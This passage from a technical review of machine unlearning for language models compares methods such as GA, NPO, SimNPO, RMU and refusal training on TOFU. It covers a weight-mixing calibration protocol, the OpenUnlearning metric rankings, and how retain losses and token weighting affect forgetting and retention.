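A method that forgets more usually retains less, so a table with both scores often has no winner. Wang, Han and colleagues propose a protocol called unlearning with control, which brings every method to about the same retention and then compares forgetting alone. It does this by mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models:

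mixed weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × unlearned weights

At α = 0 the model is the original, and at α = 1 it is the fully unlearned one. The protocol uses binary search to find the largest α at which ES on retained data stays above a chosen fraction of its original value, 0.95 for Phi-1.5 and 0.90 for Llama-2-7B. The search starts at α = 0.5 and moves up if the mixture retains enough and down if it doesn't. This works because both ES scores change smoothly with α and almost always in the same direction. Wang, Han and colleagues found hyperparameters much harder to use this way, because small changes to them had large and uneven effects.

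After tuning and mixing, these were the ES scores on the forget set, where lower is better:

| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.804 | 0.774 | 0.831 | 0.597 | 0.562 | 0.530 |
| GA | 0.133 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.375 | 0.296 | 0.249 |
| GA + ordinary retain loss | 0.029 | 0.339 | 0.098 | 0.345 | 0.414 | 0.494 |
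| GA + KL penalty | 0.052 | 0.095 | 0.279 | 0.212 | 0.377 | 0.491 |
| Training on refusals | 0.239 | 0.550 | 0.740 | 0.600 | 0.452 | 0.550 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 0.254 | 0.110 | 0.370 | 0.126 | 0.377 | 0.350 |
| RMU | 0.509 | 0.403 | 0.753 | 0.468 | 0.425 | 0.521 |

No method is best on every model and split. Some form of GA with a retain loss is best on all three Llama splits. On Phi-1.5, NPO is best on the smallest split and plain GA is best on the other two. Wang, Han and colleagues attribute plain GA's wins to overfitting. On paraphrased versions of the 5% split, plain GA lowered ES only from 0.237 to 0.235, so most of what the model forgot was the exact wording.

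The calibration is also less strict than described. For Llama-2-7B, retention should stay above about 0.745, but the printed values range from 0.70 to 0.79. This may be because the published algorithm returns the last α it tried, even if that α failed the test.

Wang, Han and colleagues also used the protocol to test ordinary changes to training, starting from GA with the KL penalty. With Llama-2-7B on the 5% split, stopping earlier lowered ES on the forget set from 0.095 to 0.023 and raised retention from 0.72 to 0.79. On the 10% split, a higher temperature in the forget loss, which makes the model's predictions less certain during training, lowered ES from 0.279 to 0.073, though retention fell from 0.78 to 0.69. These gains are about as large as the differences between the losses in the table, so researchers who tune the stopping point only for their own method could easily credit their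 loss with a gain that came from the tuning.

### OpenUnlearning's metrics and ranking

Dorna and colleagues first used *OpenUnlearning* to decide which metrics to trust. Their overall score for a metric combines the separation and retraining tests described earlier with a test that stores the weights at 4-bit precision. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, because nobody would use them. ES scored highest, at 0.85, followed by exact memorisation at 0.80 and the Truth Ratio at 0.73. Plain probability scored 0.72 and ROUGE 0.70, and the four attacks that try to detect training data scored between 0.61 and 0.71.

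Exact memorisation is the share of positions at which the model's most likely token is the true one, given the true tokens before it. Unlike with ES, a single late mismatch has little effect on it, since one wrong token in 20 lowers the score only to 0.95.

These tests don't validate FQ, because Dorna and colleagues did not test the p-value from comparing the Truth Ratio with the retrained model's. They tested the Truth Ratio as a direct measure of knowledge, in a form they had modified for that purpose. They also ran all the tests on one small model and one TOFU split.

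They then compared eight methods on TOFU. The overall score is the harmonic mean of three others. The forgetting score combines ES, exact memorisation, the Truth Ratio and the probability of a paraphrased answer, and is higher when the model knows less. The privacy score comes from the four detection attacks. The utility score combines MU with a classifier's rating of how fluent the replies to forget questions are. The last column here is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility alone, worked out from the printed scores:

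| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Training on refusals | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
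| DPO with refusals | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Gradient difference | 0.009 | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Leaving privacy out of the ranking nearly reverses the order. Gradient difference moves from last place to first, and SimNPO falls from first to sixth. The tuning ignored privacy, which a developer can't measure without a retrained model. Methods therefore ended up with settings that forget heavily, which the final ranking penalised. SimNPO may have won partly because it was hard to make it forget that heavily.

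The ranking also helps explain the dispute over SimNPO. Fan and colleagues found that it beat NPO, while Yang and colleagues found that it left more extractable text in every setting. Dorna and colleagues' results are consistent with both findings, because SimNPO forgot less than NPO (0.32 against 0.52) but almost exactly matched the retrained model's score of 0.31. Whether SimNPO is better depends on whether the goal is to match the retrained model or to erase as much as possible.

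### The fading weight and the reference model

The comparison of NPO with GA in unlearning with control is close to a direct test of NPO's fading weight, because both methods used the same KL penalty on retained data. On Llama-2-7B, GA had the lower ES on the forget set on all three splits. On Phi-1.5, NPO did better on two splits and tied on the third. These results don't support the claim that a fading weight makes forgetting more effective.

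However, the protocol may hide the main benefit of a fading weight. Mixing in the original model's parameters undoes some over-forgetting for every method, including GA. Dorna and colleagues did no mixing, and NPO kept 0.99 of its utility score while gradient difference kept 0.79. The fading weight therefore seems to protect a model that isn't corrected after unlearning, as Zhang and colleagues intended.

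SimNPO beat NPO in Dorna and colleagues' overall ranking, which gives some support for removing the original model as a reference. But SimNPO also divides by answer length, so the ranking can't separate the effects of the two changes. The *OpenUnlearning* comparison also doesn't test Fan and colleagues' main argument, which concerns forget sets that the model has only partly memorised.

### Weights on single tokens

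Neither comparison includes WGA, TNPO or SatImp, so the evidence for token-wise weights comes from other studies. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tuned their methods using the unlearning with control protocol, which makes their comparison with NPO fairer than most. But they also proposed the token-wise losses, and the papers that introduced the protocol, WGA and SatImp share several authors. The closest to an independent check is Luong and Chen's comparison under *OpenUnlearning*'s default settings, in which NPO beat WGA on TOFU every time.

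Unlearning with control gives evidence against one way of choosing tokens. Wang, Han and colleagues tried applying GA only to the tokens that the model still found most likely, to spare those it had already forgotten. On Llama-2-7B, this raised ES on the forget set from 0.052 to 0.611 on the 1% split and from 0.279 to 0.471 on the 10% split. It helped on two of Phi-1.5's splits, but they judged it unreliable. Yang and colleagues also found that all-or-nothing selection did worse than gradual weights. Both groups selected tokens by probability, so neither result counts against selecting the words that express the fact to be forgotten, which none of these comparisons tests.

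### Training toward a new answer

The studies agree that training a model to give a new answer is not enough to make it forget the old one. Training on refusals had the lowest forgetting score in Dorna and colleagues' ranking, at 0.08, and was among the weakest methods in unlearning with control. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' runs, it made recitation easier. With Phi-1.5 on the 1% split, ES on the forget set rose from 0.597 to 0.847. Refusal training changes how the model begins its answer, but ES is measured by giving the model as much of the old answer's opening as it needs to recite the rest.

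The evidence on adding a new answer to NPO is less clear. In Dorna and colleagues' ranking, AltPO forgot slightly more than NPO and had the same privacy score. AltPO was designed to give sensible replies, but NPO had the higher utility score, which includes the fluency of those replies (0.99 against 0.95). NPO evidently didn't produce much gibberish with these settings. However, the fluency classifier can't detect fluent replies that contradict the question, which were part of Mekala and colleagues' complaint about NPO.

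*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* addresses this question by measuring how updates during training affect the model's final answers. Its method, endpoint probing, records the trained model's answers to a set of held-out questions. At each saved checkpoint, it then computes the dot product of the gradient of the loss on those answers and the gradient of the training loss. A positive value means that the next update makes the final answers more likely. Because gradients add up, the method can separately score the part of a loss that makes a good answer more likely and the part that makes a bad one less likely. In tests with DPO and a reinforcement learning method, the score closely tracked the actual change after one step.

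For NPO, the researchers trained Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion parameters on TOFU's 5% split for 70 steps and computed the score every 10 steps. The score stayed positive throughout, so NPO steers a model steadily toward a particular way of answering, even though its loss includes no preferred answer. Because NPO's own updates produced the final model, their overall effect was almost guaranteed to favour its answers, but the result also shows that the direction never reversed. Endpoint probing can't show whether the final answers are any good, because steady progress toward gibberish would score just as well.

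The results for DPO bear more directly on AltPO because both use the same form of loss. The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on pairs of better and worse answers. On questions like those in training, the term that raises the better answer's probability mostly determined the direction of learning, while the term that lowers the worse answer's probability had no clear direction. On related questions from another dataset, the better-answer term also set the direction at first, but the roles later reversed. A Qwen model showed a similar late shift.

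If AltPO behaves the same way, its alternate answers determine what the model says about the forgotten authors, while the penalty on the old answers may affect its replies on related topics late in training. That would fit Mekala and colleagues' finding that the alternates keep replies sensible. But the DPO experiments used general preference data, and nobody has yet run the probe on a loss that combines forgetting with a replacement answer.

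### Divergences and retain losses

These comparisons don't test the choice of divergence. Neither unlearning with control nor *OpenUnlearning* includes FLAT, JensUn or DiPO. The only method they include that trains toward an adjusted probability distribution is UNDIAL, which came third in Dorna and colleagues' ranking. It kept 0.78 of its utility and forgot slightly less than the retrained model. UNDIAL's rank is weak evidence about divergences in general, because no other method in the ranking used the same target with a different measure of distance.

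Of these design choices, the retain loss has the strongest support. Wang, Han and colleagues call it indispensable for GA-based methods, and on Llama-2-7B, adding either an ordinary retain loss or a KL penalty cut the calibrated ES on the forget set by at least 40% on every split. It is less clear which of the two is better. After calibration, the ordinary loss did better on two of the three Llama splits. The KL penalty did better on the third and on all three Phi-1.5 splits, though only barely on the largest. The two also needed different weights, 2 for the ordinary loss and 10 for the KL penalty, so a comparison that gives every retain loss a weight of 1 would test neither at its best.
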